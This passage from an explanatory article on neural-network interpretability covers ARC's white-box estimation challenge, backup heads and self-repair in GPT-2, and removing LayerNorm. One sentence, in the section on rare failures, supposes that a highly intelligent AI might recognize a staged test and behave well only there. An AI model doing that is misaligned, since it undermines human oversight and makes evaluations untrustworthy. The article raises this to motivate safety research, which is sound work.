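This is probably the most promising attempt so far, but it relies on a simplification that removes the errors one must predict to estimate accuracy. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100 percent. All of its mistakes on ordinary inputs must therefore involve the other eight numbers, and explaining how it handles the two largest doesn't reveal how often the others interfere. Keane had also observed many of these regularities by running the network, while a mechanistic estimate requires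 deducing them from the weights.

Another reader reported software that exactly reproduces the outputs of AlgZoo networks from their weights. Exact results for individual inputs don't solve ARC's problem either, because ARC wants to find the average over all inputs without working through them one at a time.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a solution, with or without AI help. When ARC announced a contest on an easier problem in 2026, it wrote that designing good estimation methods for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models".

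### Networks that get easier as they widen

The easier problem is to estimate the average output of an MLP whose weights are random, as they are before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this without running the network on any input. A network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC can't explain.

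The method follows a whole distribution of inputs through the network at once. In a simple version, it keeps the mean μ of every neuron and a table Σ of covariances, which records how much each neuron varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Each layer then takes two steps:

1. Multiplying by the weights W changes the mean to Wμ and the covariances to WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
2. For the activation function, the method assumes that each neuron's value follows a normal distribution, and calculates what ReLU does to it. For example, a neuron with mean 0 and variance 1 comes out with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The covariance between two different neurons is multiplied by each one's probability of being positive.

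The second step is an approximation, because the values in a real network don't follow a normal distribution exactly. More accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants, statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution. The mean is the first-order cumulant, the covariances are second-order, and third-order cumulants describe skew and three-way relationships between neurons. Wu and colleagues call the highest order tracked K.

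The approximation improves with width because each neuron in a wide random network adds up small contributions from many others, which brings the total close to a normal distribution, and any two neurons are only weakly correlated. For networks with n neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues found that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. At any fixed depth, their algorithm is faster than sampling once the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments gave similar results for ReLU.

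Depth makes the approximation worse, because each layer starts from the previous layer's approximate distribution. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers the squared error is at most proportional to

(L/n)^K

so doubling the depth does as much harm as halving the width. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. At width 256, the better versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method is often slower than sampling in actual running time, since ARC hasn't tried to optimize the code.

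ARC's contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, tested how far others could push such methods. The first prize round used 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that round were mostly variations of sampling, so the organizers made the networks wider and shallower for the second round. A contestant who writes as jamesrahenry had already measured where the balance tips and posted the results in a forum thread, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*:

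| Layers | 64 neurons wide | 256 neurons wide | 1,024 neurons wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

*Squared error of a sampling-free method divided by that of sampling with the same computation. Below 1, the sampling-free method wins. Selected medians from the forum thread.*

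The deeper rows of the table are noisy, but at every depth the method works better on the network with 1,024 neurons per layer than on the one with 64, even though the wider network has 256 times as many weights.

ARC encouraged contestants to use AI systems, and jamesrahenry reports that in nearly all the write-ups from the first round's final wave, AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. A similar effort on the trained AlgZoo networks would better test whether they are inherently hard or have just received little attention.

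### What training changes

ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with each step of training as the inductive step. It doesn't yet have the inductive step. The hope that one exists rests on the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In its current form, the principle says that every network architecture M has an estimator G which, given the weights θ, a short explanation π and a randomly chosen question c about the network, satisfies

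E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

in about the time of 1/ε² runs. E and Var stand for an average and a variance over the variable below them. The left side is the estimator's squared error, and the right side is the error of sampling with that many runs.

ARC gives an example of why this might be true. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that the discrepancy must have a cause that an explanation can identify. For example, several parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs. Or the output might depend on only ten of the bits, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations instead of running 10,000 samples. This is an argument from examples, and ARC calls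 the principle only semi-formal because nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely.

A layer of 256 neurons contains about 175 million groups of four. In a wide random network, the joint effects of such groups are small enough to ignore, but training may make a few of them large, and the estimator needs information about which ones. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice" that a program updates at each training step. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, although ARC doubts that this works in its simplest form.

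ARC wants to watch the training because studying the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would not show how it works. Ordinary training probably doesn't do this, but ARC wants methods that work in the worst case.

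Progress on trained networks has been limited. In 2025 ARC reported a partial solution for MLPs with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because it is only reliable for random weights and the weights stop being random during training. An ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) that there was not "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

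The AlgZoo networks would be difficult for this method even without training. The largest of the three has ten steps and 16 neurons, so its ratio of depth to width is 0.63, compared with 0.016 for an MLP with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It also uses the same weights at every step. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs because reusing weights allows complicated structure to arise by chance.

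### More neurons or longer sequences?

The three AlgZoo networks can't show whether larger hidden size or longer sequences made the analysis harder, because both increased together: hidden size rose from 2 to 4 to 16, and sequence length from 2 to 3 to 10. Three networks, with none between 32 and 432 weights, are also too few to estimate how fast difficulty grows.

The equations suggest that length matters more, at least for checking cases. With two inputs, the first step splits the inputs in half by the sign of the first number. At the second step, each neuron adds at most one dividing line to each half. A network with d neurons therefore has at most 2(d + 1) regions, which gives the six cases of the smallest network. A network with 16 neurons would have at most 34 regions, which an analyst could go through in an afternoon, even though it would have 304 weights, almost ten times as many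 as the network for which ARC had to look for symmetries.

Such a network might still be hard to explain in other ways, since its 16 densely connected neurons might have no individual meaning. Researchers could test the prediction by training 16-neuron networks on two or three numbers and four-neuron networks on ten numbers, then comparing how hard they are to analyze. The small networks might fail to learn the longer task, though, and a network that has not learned its task raises different problems.

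### Is the standard too strict?

Researchers who judge explanations by whether they help with a particular task can reply that hardly anyone needs to understand a network this well. The accuracy of the 432-weight network is easy to measure. The partial account already describes how some of its neurons track the largest number, and helped ARC build a more accurate network. Engineers also rely on plenty of software whose failure rate they have measured but could not derive from the code.

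This reply is convincing for ordinary averages but less convincing for rare failures, which are ARC's main concern and which sampling usually misses. In a test on random networks, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error under 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. ARC wants to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations, and points out that a highly intelligent system may recognize a staged test and behave well in it.

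The AlgZoo challenge, however, is to estimate an average accuracy of about 95 percent, and sampling estimates such averages well. A method could fail this challenge and still be useful for rare events. Estimating how often the 10-weight network fails would be closer to ARC's purpose. That rate is about 1 in 13,000, and the mechanistic estimate of it was much better than the sampling estimate.

ARC also argues that because language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first be able to explain these networks. This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to people with that goal. ARC describes its own approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not" interpretability.

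## How does redundancy hide what a component does?

Redundancy hides what a component does because the rest of the network can make up for the component's removal, so ablating it does little or no damage. Suppose two attention heads each add 4 points to the right answer's score, while the best wrong answer has 3 points. With both heads, the right answer scores 8. Removing just one leaves it with 4, which is still enough to win. An analyst who removes one head at a time and checks the accuracy would conclude that both are useless. But removing both drops the right answer's score to 0, and the network answers wrongly.

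Measuring scores instead of accuracy would reveal these two heads, since removing either one lowers the score by 4 points. But it wouldn't reveal a backup, which adds its 4 points only when A's are missing. Ablations can also mislead when B cancels A. In that case, another head provides the 4 points the network needs, A adds 4 more, and B responds to A by subtracting 4.

| Network | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
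|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are copies | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B is a backup for A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B cancels A | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

*Score of the right answer in three made-up networks. The best wrong answer scores 3.*

Removing A alone doesn't change the score if B is a backup for A or if B cancels A's effect. Joint ablation, which removes several components at once, distinguishes these cases. If B is a backup, removing it lowers the score by 4 points once A is gone, but has no effect while A is present. If B is a head that cancels A, the score rises by 4 points when B is removed with A present, and doesn't change when B is removed after A.

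It is hard to know which components to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 9 million billion groups of eleven. A group of eleven is realistic, because eleven heads turned out to share one job in the model's most famous circuit.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, and the model prefers the right name in 99.3 percent of such sentences. The circuit has 26 heads, which find the name that has appeared only once:

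1. At the second "John", several heads detect that this name has occurred before, and where. Some of them are induction heads.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. Three "name movers" attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

Two "negative name movers" also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so limits the penalty for its mistakes.

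Researchers removed the three known name movers to check whether they had found them all. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 percent, because other heads now supplied the name. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two mostly copied "John".

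A faithfulness score didn't reveal the problem. The 26-head circuit reproduced 87 percent of the model's average lead of 3.56 logits. A smaller circuit with no backups or negative name movers came even closer to the full model's lead. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, completeness. If C is the circuit, M is the full model and F is the average lead, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

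should be small for every set K of components in the circuit. A circuit that leaves out a backup fails this test when K contains the heads that the backup replaces.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits, almost as much as the original lead. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning.

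### Finding backups without testing every group

The search is much shorter if the analyst already knows the main components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each remaining head matters before and after the main ones are removed, and ranks the heads by the increase. For the three name movers, this takes 284 evaluations of the model instead of millions of billions. The ranking picks out backups rather than heads that cancel the main ones, because removing the main heads increases a backup's effect and shrinks a cancelling head's effect.

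In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads, with similar damage to the model, the figure fell to 40 percent, so the method was detecting replacements for the name movers and not just a general reaction to damage. The best score based on single components in the intact model reached 67 percent. Gong and colleagues also proved that no score of this kind can distinguish a completely inactive backup from a component that does nothing.

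The evidence for other circuits is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the heads found with the ranking to a circuit of induction heads worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than simply adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

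The method also needs a starting point. For a backup, direct logit attribution can provide one by estimating how much a component's output directly raises or lowers each answer's score. In the made-up network with a backup, it gives A its full 4 points even though removing A changes nothing. This mismatch suggests that something is compensating for the removal. But direct logit attribution becomes less reliable for components further from the output, so redundancy in early layers is harder to notice.

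### How large is the compensation?

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to tolerate damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as a general explanation. They removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Compensation was strongest when they removed middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

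When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a language model, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, like a backup. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less, much as one half of a cancelling pair would if the other half were removed.

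Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. Researchers found it in several families of models, mostly in the later layers, but it varied so much that they doubted it had a single explanation. When the same head was removed, the model might make up almost none of the head's contribution on one word and more than all of it on another, so removing the head improved the second prediction.

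The final normalization causes some of this repair, even when no other component changes what it does. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, and the normalization then enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this alone offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers, but they consider the figure only a rough guide. Individual neurons can also do a substantial part of the repair. When they removed one head from Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most offset a tenth or more of the head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases. The neuron responsible usually varies from case to case. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the words they examined.

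Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these sources separately on the indirect-object task. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers contributing more, 0.32 from suppressing heads (similar to the negative name movers) subtracting less, and 0.14 from normalization.

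Gupta and colleagues then compared six models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but share the same training data. When they removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits, the model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the model with 12 billion restored only about 0.12. In the smaller model, the suppressing heads normally subtract an amount equal to about a quarter of the final lead, so they can restore a lot when the signal they respond to weakens. In the larger model, they subtract only about a twentieth.

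If this holds more widely, removing one component at a time should be less misleading in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second model family, OPT. But both families are several years old, and the evidence covers only one task.

### Do backups switch on?

Most studies of self-repair compare a network with and without a component. These two measurements can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to a signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore changes the signal in steps.

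They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, just one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons' signal to a level λ, where 1 is normal, 0 carries no information about whether the statement is true, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They found that the contribution of most later components to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

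contribution = b + γλ

Here b is the component's contribution when the signal is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Lines fitted at signal values of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 percent of each component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ, meaning they worked against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. On their account, self-repair happens when a counterweight has less signal to oppose, without any component switching on.

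The formula covers both backups and cancelling heads, which can respond to the signal in the same way (γ = −4) and differ only in their baseline, b. With b = 4, a component adds nothing normally and 4 points when the signal is gone, like the backup in the table. With b = 0, it subtracts 4 points normally and nothing when the signal is gone, like the head that cancels A.

The backup name movers partly fit this picture. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the indirect-object circuit followed a line with a negative slope. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model and 1.68 with the name movers removed, and that the response grew as more name movers were removed. The backups therefore replace much of the lost contribution, in addition to what they contribute normally. When Gong and colleagues removed the name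 movers and held the backups at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits.

The straight-line relationship may not hold generally. Ahmad and colleagues tested it in current model families on only one task, and they chose components whose weights already pointed towards words about truth or falsehood. In GPT-2 small, three of the ten heads didn't fit it.

### What does an explanation need to include?

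Some of these effects only distort the test's results, while others are part of the algorithm. Repair through normalization is mostly a side effect of the ablation, so an analyst explaining the model's normal behavior can leave it out. Exact copies are part of the algorithm but add little to its description, because "heads A and B both copy the name" is hardly longer than "head A copies the name".

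Backups matter more if the explanation has to predict what happens when someone changes the network. An explanation that leaves out the name movers' backups is nearly right for ordinary sentences, but an engineer who relied on it and deleted the three name movers would fail to disable the behaviour. Rushing and Nanda also report that backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, so anyone explaining the whole model would have to study these heads anyway. The extra work would be finding out when each one takes over from another.

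Cancellation complicates the algorithm most, because it happens even when no component has been removed. An explanation that left out the negative name movers would predict the right name but give it too large a lead. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that cancellation between neighbouring layers is common. In five of seven families of open models, what a layer adds to the residual stream tends to point partly opposite to what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two vectors are equally long, a layer removes about a fifth of what the previous one wrote.

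This cancellation develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 percent of the way through training and visible by 21 percent. Patrawala and colleagues also showed by intervention that a layer corrects more when the previous layer writes more. They suggest that layers write candidate features and the next layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, an analyst who describes one layer's output may be describing something that the next layer removes. They did not find the effect in GPT-2, the source of much of what researchers know about self-repair.

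### When several explanations fit

Redundancy can also leave an analyst with more than one explanation. In the network with two copies, A and B each reproduce every answer alone, so both pass as circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

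They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or over 45,000 in all. One reason is that the same neuron can match different gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if the analyst counts any output above 0.5 as "true", but an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. XOR can be built from either gate, for example as "a or b, but not both".

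Starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that match it still left more than one possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Every match had passed a causal test, in which changing an intermediate value in the algorithm had to have the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change to the neurons.

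Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. Spare capacity therefore seems to let more explanations fit the same network. These tasks are extremely simple, though. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and a task with more would rule out many of the interpretations.

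Some of this ambiguity also comes from a lenient test, which only required the circuits to reproduce the network's answers. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reject A alone and B alone, because the full network still works after the analyst removes the circuit's only head. The explanation that either head is enough would pass. But the completeness test wouldn't settle whether a neuron is an OR gate or an AND gate.

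Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing between explanations by asking when two are equivalent. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they produce a sample by altering parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour. They check whether the internal activations of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of another network. If they don't, the two networks probably share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what it is.

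Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier findings that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the task.

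An analyst could save work by explaining a small model and showing that a larger one is equivalent to it. But the analyst first has to know which parts of each model don't matter. Redundancy makes this hard because a backup component can look irrelevant until another component is removed.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions, so having both does no harm. The reply is convincing when explanations agree about every intervention. But the explanations "head A supplies the answer" and "head B supplies the answer" agree about every normal run and give opposite predictions about removing head A.

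However, an analyst can check only a small fraction of the possible interventions. The indirect-object circuit matched GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, but not when they searched for sets that would expose a difference. Two explanations that agree on every test so far could likewise disagree on an intervention that nobody has tried.

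## How much trouble does normalization cause?

Normalization makes one popular measurement badly wrong, but removing it seems to leave most of the difficulty of explaining a language model. Researchers have tested the effect of normalization more cleanly than that of any other property so far, by removing it from trained models and comparing the two versions.

LayerNorm, the kind of normalization in GPT-2, takes the d numbers in the residual stream at one position and computes

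LayerNorm(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the average of the d numbers and σ is their standard deviation:

σ = √(average of (x − μ)² + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. γ and β are lists of d learned numbers that stretch and shift each entry. RMSNorm leaves out μ and β:

RMSNorm(x) = γ × x / √(average of x² + ε)

Most language models with downloadable weights released after 2023 use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026).

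### Why the division is the problem

An analyst can fold most of this formula into neighbouring weights. If γ multiplies a number by 2 and the next matrix multiplies it by 3, a single matrix entry of 6 does both. β becomes a constant that the next layer adds. Subtracting the mean takes only additions and fixed multiplications, so they can build it into the matrices too. After that, LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same operation, a division by the size of the stream, as Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) notes that γ does not always feed directly into a matrix, but it is still a fixed multiplication.

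The division by σ can't be folded into the weights because σ isn't fixed. It depends on everything earlier components have written to the stream, so it differs between inputs and between positions. Suppose the stream has four numbers and two components write to it. Component A writes (7, −7, 0, 0) and component B writes (0, 0, b, −b). After the division by σ, the first two numbers are the scores of "yes" and "no", respectively.

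| b | σ | Score of "yes" | Score of "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (B removed) | 4.95 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 94% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.40 | −1.40 | 94% |
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 88% |
| 17 | 13 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 75% |

*A made-up example with γ = 1 and β = 0.*

A writes the same thing in every row and B never changes the two numbers that determine the answer, yet A's apparent effect falls by more than half as B's output grows. In a real model, almost every component influences almost every later one in this way, which is why Elhage and colleagues left normalization out when they expanded transformers into paths. The first layer is an exception because the stream there depends only on the token and its position, so an analyst can compute σ for each combination in advance.

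The usual workaround is to run the model once, record σ, and treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a widely applied trick for direct logit attribution. Fixing σ leaves the scores on that input unchanged, and the components' contributions add up to them exactly. In the last row of the table, this method attributes the whole 0.54 to A and nothing to B. That is a correct breakdown of the score, but it wrongly predicts that removing B would have no effect. Removing B would raise the score of "yes" from 0.54 to 1.41.

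### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

Heimersheim noticed that σ varies little between ordinary tokens and tried replacing it with its average. Doing this everywhere at once damaged GPT-2 small beyond repair. Doing it gradually, while continuing to train the model, worked. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters:

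1. They replaced σ with its current average in front of the first MLP layer, trained the model for a few steps so that it could adjust, and went on to the next MLP layer.
2. They did the same for the queries and keys of each attention layer, and then for the values.
3. They replaced σ in the final normalization, just before the model computes its scores.

An extra penalty during training kept σ similar across positions. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues made all the replacements between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of each model for the same number of steps but kept LayerNorm.

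| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

*Loss on filtered text, from Baroni and colleagues. Lower is better.*

The loss here is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An increase of 0.025 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 2.5 percent less probability. Some of the increase comes from the fine-tuning itself, which accounts for 0.073 of the 0.081 increase in GPT-2 Large when LayerNorm is left in place. The increase still isn't trivial. Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 in GPT-2 small is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

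The averages also depend on the filter, which excluded sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning text, such as tabs. On unfiltered text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the difference. In each, the model went wrong at a tab, a page break or a second line break that directly followed a line break, and its loss on some later tokens reached the millions. The two models had nearly the same loss on the median token.

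Baroni and colleagues describe these failures as extreme overconfidence. A likely reason is that LayerNorm keeps the final vector at a roughly constant length, and without it the scores can grow unchecked on an unfamiliar input. The version without LayerNorm is a risky stand-in for the original when an analyst wants to rule out rare failures, because the two can differ enormously on rare inputs.

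### One tool became exact and another didn't improve

Baroni and colleagues then checked whether removing LayerNorm had made two standard tools more accurate. One was direct logit attribution, which estimates an attention head's direct effect. They measured the true effect of every head in GPT-2 small by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing σ, then compared it with the tool's estimate. Over 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49 percent of the average effect. It was 58 percent in the copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm and zero in the copy without it.

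The zero follows from the algebra, since the two calculations are identical when σ is constant. The 49 percent is more informative because many published circuits rely on this tool. But even an exact figure measures only a head's direct contribution, so it can't reveal backups.

The other tool, attribution patching, is a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component the analyst wants to test. Attribution patching instead measures how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, and assumes that the response stays equally steep over the whole change:

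estimated effect = slope × (activation on the normal input − activation on the altered input)

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, and it takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many components there are. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of the method's error. If a patch only lengthens the residual stream vector, LayerNorm cancels the change, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

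To test this, Baroni and colleagues took 480 prompts from the indirect-object task ("Mary and John went to the store"), with varied names, places and objects, and paired each with versions that had the names in other orders. They patched the whole residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching was known to work badly, and added up attribution patching's errors over all positions. Removing LayerNorm should have reduced these errors, but it made no real difference. The errors without LayerNorm were on average 0.026 higher than in the copy fine-tuned with it, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

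Baroni and colleagues concluded that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear steps, such as softmax and the MLP layers. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input rises from −1 to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, but the slope at −1 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function with a similar shape. The test covered one task and one model size. It also replaced the whole stream, a large change whose effect a slope would predict poorly for almost any curved function. Removing LayerNorm might still help with smaller patches, such as patches to a single head.

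### When normalization is part of the algorithm

The division does at least one important job in GPT-2, although folding and freezing both assume it does none. Some neurons in the last MLP layer, called "confidence neurons", write large vectors in directions that barely affect the ranking of the answers. Like component B in the example, they increase σ, which shrinks all the scores together. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the output of the three main ones in GPT-2 Medium with its average, the model's predictions became over 3 percent less spread out, while its loss changed by only about 0.1 percent. In the model without LayerNorm, the same neurons were still present, but removing them had no effect. Direct logit attribution with a frozen σ would miss their function almost entirely.

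In principle, normalization can do much more. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* (Winsor, 2022) explored toy models in which LayerNorm is the only nonlinear step. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proved that, given enough layers, such a network needs only three neurons per layer to sort any set of examples into any assigned classes.

Those results concern what networks could compute, but Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026) proved in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* that training can lead to an algorithm that uses normalization. Their toy transformer has no softmax, applies the same layer repeatedly, and uses a form of RMSNorm. It receives a set of data points and has to find the direction in which they are most spread out. Training makes it converge on the power method, a textbook procedure that multiplies a random starting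 vector by a matrix computed from the data, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. If the matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, then, ignoring the rescaling, the vector (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), then (9, 1), then (27, 1), so it turns towards the first direction. Attention does the multiplying and normalization does the rescaling. Without normalization, the network couldn't learn the method exactly, even when the researchers trained each layer on the correct intermediate result. An analyst who treated normalization's division as a constant would therefore miss the rescaling step of the algorithm.

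### Newer architectures

Nobody seems to have published a version of a current frontier model without normalization. The first version of Baroni and colleagues' paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The conference version has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and says only that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance in these models. In April 2026, Baroni and colleagues still listed removing normalization from models beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia as an open question.

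*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) provides some evidence from small models with modern components. The researchers gradually faded out RMSNorm while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories. When they kept only the final normalization, the loss was 0.7 to 1.5 percent higher than in ordinary models. Fading out the final normalization too was less reliable. Without it, a model can reduce its loss on answers it already gets right by making all its scores larger. For example, if the right answer's score is 1 higher than its only rival's, its probability is 73 percent, and doubling both scores raises this to 88 percent. The researchers had to add a penalty to keep the scores from growing.

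Another approach is to train with a substitute for normalization. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) applies an S-shaped function to each number in the stream separately, and reports better results than LayerNorm or RMSNorm in several fields. One component can then no longer rescale everything that another has written, but the function is still nonlinear, so an analyst can't fold it into the adjacent weights.

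### Does its absence make a network easier to explain?

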